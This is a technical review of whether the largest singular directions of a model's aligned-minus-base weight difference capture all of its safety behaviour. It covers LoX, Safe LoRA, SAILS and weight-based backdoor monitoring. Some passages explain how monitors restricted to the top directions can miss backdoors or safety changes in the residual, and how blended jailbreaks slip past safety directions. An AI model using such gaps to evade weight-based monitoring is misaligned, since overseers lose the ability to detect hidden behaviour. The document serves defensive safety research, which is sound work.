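# Do low-rank weight-difference directions capture all of a model's safety-relevant subspace?

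## Weight differences, singular directions and what completeness means

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and longest, pre-training, uses a very large body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage, including harmful ones. Later stages turn that model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Both versions have the same set of numbers, called weights, but with somewhat different values. Anyone who has both versions can subtract the pre-trained model's weights from the assistant's. The result, called the weight difference, is the total change that the later training made to the weights.

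Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a weight difference into separate directions and ranks them by size. Several research groups have proposed that the largest few carry the model's safety training, and have built tools on that idea or close variants of it. *LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the largest directions to keep a model safe through further training. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) projects later training updates onto the weight difference. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors a running model along the 20 largest directions of each matrix it examines.

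If something outside the chosen directions also affects safety, a defence based on those directions leaves part of the model's safety unprotected. A monitor based on them misses hidden behaviour that lies outside them, and an audit passes a model with a fault there.

### What safety training changes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer mainly multiplies activations by weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying an activation a by a weight matrix W gives a new list, Wa. Activations vary with the prompt, but the weights change only when someone trains the model.

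Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide that training into pre-training, instruction fine-tuning (which teaches the model to respond to requests) and safety fine-tuning (which teaches it to respect human preferences about what it should not do). In one form of safety fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good answers, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Another form, preference training, uses comparisons in which a person marks one answer to a prompt as better than another. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model on the comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct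 Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces a method, DPO, that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model as it was before DPO as the reference.

The choice of the two models matters more to a weight difference than the training path between them. The base model is the model before the training under study, and the aligned model is the same model after training meant to make it helpful and safe. Public pairs such as Llama-2-7B and its chat version don't include a checkpoint between instruction tuning and safety tuning, so their difference mixes the effects of both, as Hsu and colleagues say of the matrices they build from such pairs. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, therefore use two differences: the ordinary aligned-minus-base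 difference, and one from base models they trained only on safe responses.

The training method can also limit the rank of the weight difference, which is its number of independent directions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the difference can have any rank the matrix's size allows. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix and learns an addition BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If B has r columns, BA has rank at most r, however large the matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *LoRA*, hypothesizing that useful changes to a model have a low "intrinsic rank". They reported that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, where the full rank goes up to 12,288.

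With LoRA, a small number of directions can capture the entire weight change by construction. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) confirms this for safety training, where the number of non-negligible singular values equals the LoRA rank that the researchers chose. Keeping that many directions per matrix therefore keeps the entire change. With full fine-tuning, keeping only a few directions always discards part of the change, because real updates are full rank in the strict sense, as Altaf (2026) points out in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*.

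### Splitting the difference into directions

For one weight matrix, write ΔW = W(aligned) − W(base). Give both versions of the matrix the same activation a, and their outputs differ by exactly ΔW·a. SVD writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each piece, the input direction vᵢ is a pattern in the incoming activation, the output direction uᵢ is the pattern that the piece adds to the outgoing one, and the singular value σᵢ sets the strength. For an incoming activation a, piece i adds σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ to the output, where vᵢ·a measures how far a points along vᵢ. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The pieces run from the largest singular value to the smallest.

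The energy of ΔW is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. A matrix with singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 has an energy of 100 + 25 + 4 + 1 = 130. The top direction holds 77% of that, and the top two together hold 96%. Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the top direction, here 130/100 = 1.3. The ordinary rank is 4 because it counts all four directions equally, whereas the weakest direction adds only 0.01 to the stable rank.

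Energy measures a direction's size, and a large direction need not have a large effect. Suppose a prompt produces an activation a with v₁·a = 1 and v₄·a = 20. The top piece then adds 10 units to the output, while the weakest, with less than 1% of the energy, adds 20. Whether either addition changes the model's answer depends on how the later layers process it.

To keep only k directions, we place u₁ to uₖ as the columns of a matrix Uₖ. The product UₖUₖᵀ is a projection that leaves unchanged any vector in the span of those directions (any vector built by scaling and adding them) and removes any component at right angles to them. Multiplying ΔW by this projection gives the top-k part, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ, and subtracting that part from ΔW leaves the residual. With k = 2 in the small example, the residual has 5 of the 130 units of energy.

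The same projection works on other matrices. Ponkshe and colleagues use it to split the weight changes from a later round of fine-tuning into the part inside the top directions of the alignment change and the part outside them.

The projection UₖUₖᵀ acts only on outputs. The input directions span a separate space, which Jain and colleagues call the row space, in contrast to the column space of the outputs. Two weight changes can write to the same output directions but take effect on entirely different prompts.

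### Where the idea came from

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treat weight differences as vectors that can be added and subtracted. Their "task vector" is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model reduced its toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts what comes next, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size did not change either figure, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the result.

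The arithmetic is approximate, though. When the same group added the task vectors for eight image tasks, the merged model reached on average 91.2% of the performance of eight specialised models. *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025) says that current ways of combining task vectors still fall short of the ideal of matching individually fine-tuned models.

Task vectors use the whole weight difference, ΔW, but safety research began to focus on a few directions in 2024. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, used activations rather than ΔW to trace the refusals of Llama-2 chat models to about 2.5% of the ranks in their weights. They also found that protecting safety-critical regions from change did not stop further fine-tuning from breaking safety. Jain and colleagues studied small models on synthetic data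 and checked their findings on Llama models where they could. They concluded that safety fine-tuning changes the weights of the MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately) only minimally, in a way that acts mainly on unsafe inputs. In Safe LoRA, Hsu and colleagues explicitly assumed that weight space has enough structure for subtracting unaligned from aligned weights to extract something related to safety. Perin and colleagues narrowed this further and treated the span of the top output directions of ΔW as the safety subspace.

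Other researchers define the safety subspace differently. *LSSF* (2026) derives its low-rank subspace from activations, as Wei and colleagues do. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that break activations into separate concepts. It defines the safety-relevant subspace as the span of the concepts whose activity differs systematically between safe refusals and harmful completions. These subspaces need not coincide with the top directions of ΔW or with one another. A claim about "the safety subspace" therefore means little unless the reader knows which method produced the subspace.

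### Sufficient, necessary, specific, complete

Most experiments in this area report a change in a model's score on a chosen safety test. The score is usually the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. These experiments can support different claims about a set of directions.

- The directions are sufficient if adding them alone to the base model reproduces the aligned model's measured safety.
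- They are necessary if the aligned model loses its measured safety without them.
- They are specific if they affect safety and little else.
- A subspace is complete if nothing outside it affects any safety behaviour in the stated scope, alone or in combination.

Completeness is a claim about all the directions that were not chosen, unlike sufficiency, necessity and specificity, which are claims about the chosen ones. Experiments on the chosen directions therefore do not settle completeness. For example, Perin and colleagues test sufficiency when they choose k, the smallest number of directions that, when added to the base model, brings the attack success rate to within one percentage point of the aligned model's.

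Directions can be sufficient, necessary and specific without being complete, as the locks on a shop illustrate. The owner of an unprotected shop hires a locksmith, who fits a strong lock on the front door and two small latches on the back window. The owner tests the work only by pushing the front door. The lock is sufficient, because the shop would pass this test even if the locksmith had fitted nothing else. It is necessary, because the door opens without it. It is specific, because it doesn't affect the lights, the heating or the till. But it is not complete, because the latches also keep burglars out, and a guard who watches only the lock will not notice if someone removes them.

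The two latches illustrate the words "in combination". Either latch alone holds the window shut, so it opens only when both are off. An inspector who removes one latch at a time, putting the first back before removing the second, will find no effect either time and may conclude that neither latch matters.

A model can pass a benchmark of plainly worded harmful requests with only the top-k part, even if other safety behaviours depend on directions in the residual. Testing more kinds of behaviour can reveal that the top-k part is not sufficient. But any list of tests is finite, while completeness covers every safety behaviour in the scope, including those that no one has thought to test.

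### Complete for the change, or for the whole model

The narrower scope is the change that safety training made. Here the full weight difference, ΔW, is complete by construction, because adding it to the base model gives exactly the aligned model. The open question is how much of ΔW can be left out. The subspace needs to be small because, after full fine-tuning, the directions of ΔW together usually span the entire space, which makes the full set trivially complete and useless as a tool.

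Researchers also leave out whole matrices before they rank any directions. Zhong and Raghunathan decompose only the two matrices per layer that write directly into the model's running activations. Altaf measures all the attention and MLP matrices but excludes the embeddings, which turn tokens into activations, and the output head, which turns the final activations back into tokens. A safety-relevant change in an excluded matrix falls outside the subspace for any choice of k.

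The wider scope is all of the model's safety behaviour, wherever it came from. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for five key steps to commit fraud. To decline it properly, a model has to understand that the user wants instructions, recognise that fraud is illegal and harmful, and then write a refusal. Much of that understanding presumably dates from pre-training, so it sits in the base model's weights and the subtraction cancels it. An edit that damaged the model's understanding of fraud could weaken its refusals while moving the weights along directions in which ΔW is tiny or zero.

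Ponkshe and colleagues write that, in production training, developers explicitly introduce safety only during alignment. If true, this would bring the two scopes closer together. It may describe common practice, but it is an assumption about developers rather than a fact about weights. A developer who filtered dangerous material out of the pre-training text would already have put some safety into the base model, and comparing aligned and base weights could not reveal it. Even where the premise holds, refusals still depend on what the base model learned before alignment.

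The choice of scope also affects monitoring. Zhong and Raghunathan look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase triggers, but they aim only to find behaviour that arose during fine-tuning. A backdoor planted at that stage must show up somewhere in the full weight difference, whether or not it appears among the top 20 directions. If the backdoor was already in the base model and fine-tuning left it unchanged, the subtraction cancels it out, and keeping more directions will not recover it.

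## What the mathematics guarantees and what it leaves open

Anyone who keeps only the top-k part of a weight difference can rely on a theorem that Carl Eckart and Gale Young published in 1936. Among all matrices of rank k or lower, the top-k part is the closest to ΔW in Frobenius distance. To compute that distance between two matrices, subtract one from the other, square every entry of the result, add up the squares and take the square root. When M is the top-k part, the squared distance is

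‖ΔW − M‖² = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + σ²ₖ₊₃ + …

which is the energy of the residual. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, note that the top-k part is also the best choice under every other measure of matrix size that rotations leave unchanged. One such measure, the largest singular value, puts a limit on outputs. For any activation a, replacing ΔW with its top-k part changes the matrix's output by at most σₖ₊₁ times the length of a.

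### Close in weights, far apart in behaviour

That limit can still be large compared with the change that safety training made. Suppose ΔW has two singular values, 10 and 1. Its energy is 101, and the first direction holds 100 of that, or 99%. If a prompt produces an activation with a component of 0.05 along the first input direction and 2 along the second, the first direction changes the output by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 and the second by 1 × 2 = 2. These changes are at right angles, so the total squared change is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, and the rank-1 part keeps only 0.25 of it, or about 6%. For this prompt, keeping the second direction instead would preserve the other 94%, even though it approximates ΔW far less well.

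A direction's share of the energy equals its average share of the squared output change only if activations are equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions. Researchers don't generally expect activations to meet these conditions. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026), for example, models the activations at a layer with a "spiked" distribution, in which a few directions vary much more than the rest. Some methods therefore weight the decomposition by measured activations. Even if the chosen directions capture most of the output change on average, they can miss it on rare prompts, and safety often depends on such prompts, for example a jailbreak or the secret phrase of a backdoor.

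A small push can be enough, after processing by the later layers, to change the first word of an answer from "Sure" to "Sorry", while a much larger push in another direction may make no difference. Altaf shows that the singular values of an update reveal little on their own about its effect. He took the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and added to each matrix a random update with exactly the same singular values as the real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update produces the instruct model, which scored 64.5% with its own chat format. The two updates have identical energy, rank and stable rank in every matrix, so none of those measures can distinguish the update that destroyed most of the model's accuracy from the one that made it an assistant.

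Some evidence also suggests that small singular values matter in practice, though it comes from whole weight matrices rather than weight differences. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reviews this evidence. In a BERT language model fine-tuned to compare sentences, removing the smallest 10% of each layer's singular values reduced performance as much as removing the second-largest 10%. Staats and colleagues (2025) found that removing the smallest 10% can do more damage than removing larger components, depending on the type of matrix and on fine-tuning. Other work in the review found accuracy largely unchanged after removing the smallest 5 to 15%, so the evidence is mixed. *SMoA* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, concludes that nobody should assume in advance that the discarded energy is negligible.

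### One direction can blend two behaviours

SVD always returns directions at right angles to one another, but the behaviours that a model learns need not be at right angles. Suppose training teaches a model two things of equal strength: to refuse requests for weapons instructions, and to lay out answers about programming in numbered steps. Weapons requests produce the input pattern p₁, and the training adds q₁ to the output. Programming questions produce p₂, and the training adds q₂. All four vectors have length 1. The input patterns are at right angles, but the output patterns are 60 degrees apart, so q₁·q₂ = 0.5. The weight difference is

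ΔW = q₁p₁ᵀ + q₂p₂ᵀ

The squared singular values of ΔW are the non-zero eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW. Written in terms of p₁ and p₂, that matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, so its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The singular values of ΔW are their square roots, about 1.22 and 0.71. The top input direction lies midway between p₁ and p₂, and the top output direction lies midway between q₁ and q₂.

The top direction holds 75% of the energy but isolates neither behaviour. If a researcher keeps only that direction, a weapons request and a programming question get the same output change, (q₁ + q₂)/2, which is 30 degrees away from the change either prompt should get. Everything that distinguishes the two behaviours is in the residual, which adds (q₁ − q₂)/2 for a weapons request and subtracts it for a programming question.

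With k = 2 this difficulty disappears because the two output directions span the same plane as q₁ and q₂. The subspace can therefore be right even when neither of the directions SVD returns has a clear meaning. SVD recovers the two behaviours separately only if their inputs are at right angles, their outputs are at right angles and their strengths differ. Ordinary training does not enforce these conditions.

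### The cut-off carries the whole claim

To see why the full set of directions is trivially complete, take a ΔW with m outputs and at least m inputs, and suppose its rank is m. Its m output directions are at right angles to one another in a space of m dimensions, so they span the whole space. The projection UₘUₘᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, and nothing lies outside the subspace. The same subspace is complete for arithmetic and French grammar too. A matrix of random numbers almost always has full rank, so its directions would pass just as well. (If a matrix has more outputs than inputs, the same argument applies to its input directions.)

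Weight differences from full fine-tuning are close to full rank, even when singular values smaller than a hundredth of the largest are ignored. Across thirteen released pairs of models, Altaf found that on average 91–99% of the singular values met this threshold, although in three pairs much of that may come from rounding in the stored weights.

An informative claim of completeness is therefore that no direction after the first k affects safety. The Eckart–Young theorem holds for every k, so it can't be used to choose one. Zhong and Raghunathan fix k at 20, and Perin and colleagues choose it with a safety test. Ponkshe and colleagues set k as a fraction of the largest possible rank and try values from 0.01 to 0.99, or from 40 to 4,055 directions in a matrix 4,096 wide. In the example with singular values 10 and 1, a rule based on energy would accept k = 1 and lose 94% of the change on the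 prompt described there. A rule based on a safety test can miss directions that affect only behaviour the test doesn't cover.

### Layers act together

SVD treats each matrix on its own, but a model's answer depends on all of them. The simplest case is two matrices with nothing between them, so that the model computes W₂W₁a. If training changes both, the combined change is

W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

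In the first term, the effect of a direction in ΔW₁ depends on what W₂ does to it. If W₂ shrinks a direction of strength 10 by a factor of 100, that direction contributes 0.1. A direction of strength 1 that W₂ leaves unchanged contributes ten times as much. The last term appears only when both changes are present, so it cannot be found from the SVD of either weight difference alone.

Real models also have non-linear steps between matrices, which can make small residuals matter only in combination. Suppose a model refuses whenever some signal in a late layer exceeds 1. The top-k parts of two earlier layers contribute 0.45 each, and their residuals contribute 0.15 each, for a total of 1.2. Removing either residual leaves 1.05, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves 0.9, and it complies. Testing the residuals one at a time would miss this effect. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model,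 has 168 attention and MLP matrices whose residuals could add up in this way.

A large direction can also have no effect. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) analyses a pair of matrices inside a layer with no non-linear step between them. If one matrix gains a rotation and the other gains its inverse, both matrices change but their product does not. With a rotation that turns every vector by 90 degrees, each weight difference has twice the energy of the original matrix, yet the model behaves exactly as before. The paper argues that fine-tuning favours such rotations because they incur little of the usual penalties on weight changes. But the training loss also provides no gradient towards a rotation that leaves it unchanged, so measurement is needed to determine how much of a real ΔW consists of such rotations.

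### Near-equal singular values

If two singular values are equal, their individual directions are not determined, because any two perpendicular directions in the same plane, paired with the right input directions, give the same matrix. If the values are close, a small change to the matrix can rotate the directions a lot. For example, take a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1. Changing both zeros to 0.1 rotates the top direction by about 0.6 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 9.9, the same change rotates it by about 32 degrees.

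Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, prove a general limit on this turning. Let ε be the largest singular value of the disturbance and θ the angle by which the top direction turns. Then

sin θ ≤ 2(2σ₁ + ε)ε / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

With singular values 10 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.04, so the direction can turn by at most 2.3 degrees. With 10 and 9.9, it is about 2, which gives no guarantee because a sine never exceeds 1. For a subspace of the top k directions, the denominator becomes σₖ² − σₖ₊₁². The subspace is therefore well determined if the singular values drop clearly at the cut-off, even if those above it are close together.

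How clear the drop must be depends on the accuracy required. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) calculates that, in the classical version of the theorem, which concerns symmetric matrices, the gap must be about 157 times the size of the disturbance to guarantee an error of at most 0.01.

In language models, the disturbance can come from the random seed, the choice of training examples or rounding. Altaf repeated his fine-tuning runs with a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data, then compared the 16 largest output directions. On his scale, identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.02–0.04. The repeated runs scored 0.26–0.32 on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.34–0.51 on another small model, SmolLM2-360M. The overlap is far above chance, but a subspace from one run would miss much of the subspace from the next. These runs used instruction data,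 Wikipedia text and code rather than safety data. Near-equal singular values are one possible cause of the disagreement, but the runs may also have changed the models in different ways.

A weak direction can also be hidden among unrelated changes. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi study a large matrix of random noise with a few planted directions added. A planted direction weaker than a critical strength does not change the largest singular value. If it is the only one planted, the top singular directions also become unrelated to it as the matrix grows.

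For a square matrix of independent random entries, scaled so that the noise's largest singular value is 2, their formula gives a critical strength of 1. A planted direction of strength 0.9 doesn't produce a singular value that stands out from the noise. A direction of strength 1.5 does, but the direction SVD finds is still about 42 degrees away from the planted one. A real ΔW is not a planted signal plus pure noise, so these figures don't carry over directly. But a small safety-relevant change could be hidden among many other changes in the same way, and could still act strongly on the few prompts whose activations point along it.

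### What the subtraction mixes in and what it cancels

Ponkshe and colleagues note that alignment training typically aims at helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. SVD uses no labels, so it cannot separate these aims' effects on the weights, and the largest change may affect the format of answers. Even training only on safe responses teaches a model tone and length along with refusal.

Altaf tested how much of an update depends on what the model learned. He trained one model with DPO on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, which left no net preference to learn. The first model favoured the preferred answer in 65% of new pairs, and the control did in 51%. Yet the top 16 directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two runs with correct labels. In this experiment,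 the top directions came mostly from the training process and the text, and hardly at all from the preferences. The experiment used one small model with modest preference learning, the control shared half of its labelled pairs with the real run, and the data was not specifically about safety. But it shows that a direction can be large and partly repeatable without encoding what the training was meant to teach.

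The subtraction also cancels any safety that the base model already had, and some base models give answers that a judge would count as safe. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* reports that three models without any safety tuning gave safe answers to between 52.8% and 62.0% of prompts from one test set.

Those figures probably overstate how often the models refused. The prompts came from conversations in which an earlier assistant had stayed safe, and a confused answer can avoid giving harmful help without refusing. When asked for a bomb recipe, one untuned model wrote, "You're not allowed to have bombs. But I really need that bomb". On a different set of harmful instructions, the same three models averaged between 3.6 and 4.1 on a five-point scale where 5 means full compliance.

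### The SAILS recovery theorem

The same paper, from December 2025, offers a mathematical argument that direct methods of finding a safety subspace must fail. It introduces SAILS, a method that builds a subspace from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and starts LoRA training inside it. The argument begins with a model of how activations arise:

h = Cs + noise

The vector h is an activation with d entries, s lists how active each of N concepts is, and each column of C is the direction of one concept. Because N is larger than d, the concept directions must overlap. The true safety subspace is the span of the r concepts whose average activity differs between safe refusals and harmful completions. The recovery error E is the Frobenius distance between the projection onto the recovered subspace and the projection onto the true one.

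The direct method takes the average activation over safe refusals and subtracts the average over harmful completions. All the other concepts cancel, so the result lies inside the true subspace. But it is a single vector and spans only one dimension. The squared error is the sum of the two subspaces' dimensions minus twice the dimension they share:

E² = 1 + r − 2 = r − 1

The error is therefore √(r − 1), however much data the researcher collects. For a safety subspace of 16 dimensions it is about 3.9.

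This floor arises because the method returns only one vector. A method that found k independent directions inside the true subspace would have an error of √(r − k), which reaches zero when k = r. The theorem also concerns average activations, whereas the top-k part of ΔW comes from weights and can have as many dimensions as the researcher chooses. At most, the theorem is a reason not to treat a behaviour that spans several dimensions as a single direction. It does not show that weight-difference directions must miss part of the safety subspace.

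For sparse features, the paper proves an upper limit on the error. Suppose the SAE has a separate feature for each concept, and each feature's direction differs from the concept's true direction by at most ν. Let σ₀ be the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the r true directions, which is small when those directions nearly overlap. Then

E ≤ 2√r·ν / (σ₀ − √r·ν)

The error approaches zero as ν does. With r = 16 and σ₀ = 0.5, the upper bound on the error is about 0.17 when ν = 0.01. When ν = 0.1, the bound is 8, which is larger than the greatest possible distance between two 16-dimensional subspaces, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Its usefulness therefore depends on how closely real SAE features match real concepts, and nobody can measure ν directly without knowing the true concepts.

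The assumptions are demanding, since every concept unrelated to safety must have exactly the same average activity in refusals and harmful completions. Refusals tend to be shorter and more apologetic, so concepts for length and tone would also enter the subspace. The paper's definition of the safety subspace also excludes any concept that matters only in combination with another and whose own average is the same in both kinds of response.

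The paper's own experiments cast doubt on the idea that each concept has one feature. When the researchers replaced an SAE of about 16,000 features with one of about 65,000, the share of safe answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 96.8% to 94.6%. They suggest that the wider SAE splits single concepts across several related features. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) also found limits in SAEs trained on the activations that LoRA adapters add, and suggests that part of the signal may resist sparse decomposition. The reconstruction error of these SAEs levelled off at about 0.34 in one layer and 0.61 in a much later one. SAILS uses different SAEs, so this evidence is indirect.

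SAILS performs well as a training method. On Gemma-2-9B, 99.6% of its answers were safe, compared with 92.2% after full fine-tuning. But the adapters moved out of their starting subspace during training, and their output directions turned by an average of 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model. When the researchers added a penalty that held the turn to about 10 degrees on Gemma-2-2B, the share of safe answers fell from 96.8% to 95.2%. The identified subspace was a good starting point, but training worked better when the adapters could leave it. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* argues that the starting direction helps most when there are few examples relative to the number of dimensions and the estimated subspace matches the task. Starting in the identified subspace can therefore improve training even if that subspace contains only part of what is needed for safety.

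## Measurements of how concentrated the weight changes are

The share of a weight difference's energy that its top k directions capture depends on how steeply its spectrum, the list of singular values from largest to smallest, falls. Twenty directions can hold nearly all the energy if the spectrum falls steeply, but most of it stays in the residual if the spectrum falls slowly. Some studies describe the changes from fine-tuning as nearly full rank, while others find them concentrated in a few directions. Both descriptions can fit the same matrix, because the common measures give different weight to the directions with the largest singular values.

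### High rank after full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, tested whether low-rank training could closely approximate full fine-tuning. They continued pre-training Llama-2-7B on code and decomposed the weight difference at eight checkpoints, from 0.25 billion to 20 billion tokens. In one attention matrix with 4,096 directions, reaching 90% of the fine-tuned weights' energy took about half of the directions, and the weight difference had a similar spectrum. Even at the first checkpoint, reaching 90% of the weight difference's energy took 10 to 100 times more directions than a typical LoRA adapter has. The number grew with further training and was higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices.

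The group also added weak random noise to a weight matrix and obtained a spectrum much like that of full fine-tuning, so they concluded that the fine-tuned spectra were not unusual. But they noted that a low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning does not usually find it, and that instruction tuning might produce lower ranks than continued pre-training.

### Safety training on an artificial language

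Safety training looked much more targeted in the experiments of Jain and colleagues, who built an artificial language to control which inputs were unsafe. Each input combines operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", with operands, which stand for the task's subject, such as "bicycle" or "bomb". A grammar with fixed probabilities generates the operands, and each operator is a rule that replaces every symbol with another. An input is unsafe only when it pairs certain operators with certain operands, as in designing a bomb, whereas designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs is harmless.

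The researchers trained a small GPT-style model to carry out the operations, then trained it to answer every unsafe input with a "null" symbol representing a refusal. They used three forms of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. For each of the last two layers, they subtracted the first MLP matrix's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards.

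The output directions of this difference lay mostly outside the old matrix's output space, which the researchers defined by the directions holding 99% of its energy. This was much less true of a control model that received only additional ordinary instruction training. Safety training had added outputs that the old matrix barely produced. To see which inputs triggered them, the researchers scaled activations to length 1 and calculated σᵢ(vᵢ·a) for the 15 directions with the largest σᵢ. The values were close to zero for safe inputs and larger for unsafe ones.

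For jailbreaks that succeeded, however, the weight changes from safety training had about as small an effect as they did for safe inputs. One kind of jailbreak, which blended safe and unsafe text, succeeded 97.2% of the time against a model trained with DPO.

The experiment supports the idea that the largest directions act on recognisably unsafe inputs. After safety training, a single direction held nearly 62% of the variance in the model's activations on unsafe inputs, compared with 12% on safe ones. The experiment doesn't show that smaller directions are irrelevant, because the calculation covered only the top 15. The design also makes a simple change more likely, because every refusal is the same symbol, while real refusals vary more. The group found a similar pattern of output directions in Llama models, but there they compared pre-trained models with chat models, so the difference includes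 instruction training.

### Comparing an update with noise

In October 2026, Altaf tested whether the choice of measure could explain the conflicting descriptions. He fine-tuned all the weights except the embeddings in two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M. He trained each model separately on four datasets: 10,000 instructions with answers, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words in random order. All runs used the same optimiser settings and made three passes over about 1.75 million tokens for Qwen or 1.9 million for SmolLM2.

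Altaf's first attempt failed because he stored the weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so small changes were lost to rounding. Between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed, and the apparent update was an artefact. He repeated the training with 32-bit weights.

To obtain a noise baseline, he subtracted one random initialisation of the model from another. For an m × n matrix of independent random numbers, the stable rank is close to

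mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. Even pure noise therefore has a stable rank well below the maximum, so the number means little without this comparison.

The table gives Altaf's averages over Qwen's 168 attention and MLP matrices, each as a percentage of the maximum rank. Here pᵢ is direction i's share of the energy, and qᵢ is its singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values.

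| Measure | Calculation | Instruction update | Pre-trained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values of at least 1% of the largest | 97.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ) | 81.6% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | Directions needed to hold 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 38.1% | 53.7% | 75.4% |
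| Stable rank | 1 / p₁ | 9.7% | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The update is almost indistinguishable from noise when measured by the threshold count, but 4.5 times more concentrated than noise when measured by stable rank. The top direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, compared with 0.6% for noise, but it still takes more than half of the directions to reach 90%. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones that together hold most of the energy.

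These measures can give very different results for the same matrix. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 directions, one with a singular value of 7 and 999 with a singular value of 1. The threshold count is 1,000, because every value exceeds 0.07. The total energy is 49 + 999 = 1,048, so the stable rank is 1,048/49, or about 21. Yet the top direction holds less than 5% of the energy, and reaching 90% takes 896 directions. A researcher who kept only the top 21 directions because of the stable rank would discard about 93% of the energy.

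These results also address the open question about instruction tuning. Instruction updates needed 54% of the directions to reach 90% of the energy in Qwen and 44% in SmolLM2, so they are also high rank by the measure that Biderman and colleagues used. Altaf compared the update itself with noise, whereas Biderman and colleagues compared the whole fine-tuned matrix, in which the much larger pre-trained weights hide most of the update's structure.

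### Concentration without safety training

Other kinds of training also produce concentrated weight changes, so the concentration is not in itself a sign of alignment. In Qwen, the stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum after instruction training, 9.3% after training on Wikipedia and 9.4% after training on code. In SmolLM2, the instruction update fell between the other two. DPO on Qwen gave 5.3%, and the control with half of its preference labels swapped gave 5.5%. Altaf could not explain why the scrambled articles produced the most concentrated updates, with 9% of the energy in one direction for Qwen and 21% for SmolLM2.

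Altaf measured thirteen released model pairs with up to 8 billion parameters, including code and maths specialists and instruction-tuned models. Every update had a stable rank below that of noise, by a factor of 1.6 to 27. The instruction-tuned models did not stand out from the specialists, although their training differed in too many ways for a controlled comparison. None of Altaf's own training runs used safety data.

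Activations show a similar pattern. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares the shift associated with safety with shifts between ordinary categories, such as English and French or questions and statements. The safety shift was 2.7 times more concentrated in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 times more concentrated in Gemma-2-9B. The paper calls this difference modest and concludes that the shift's rank is not specific to safety.

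Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, fully fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on harmful requests paired with refusals. The stable rank of the weight difference was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, which they describe as "quite high".

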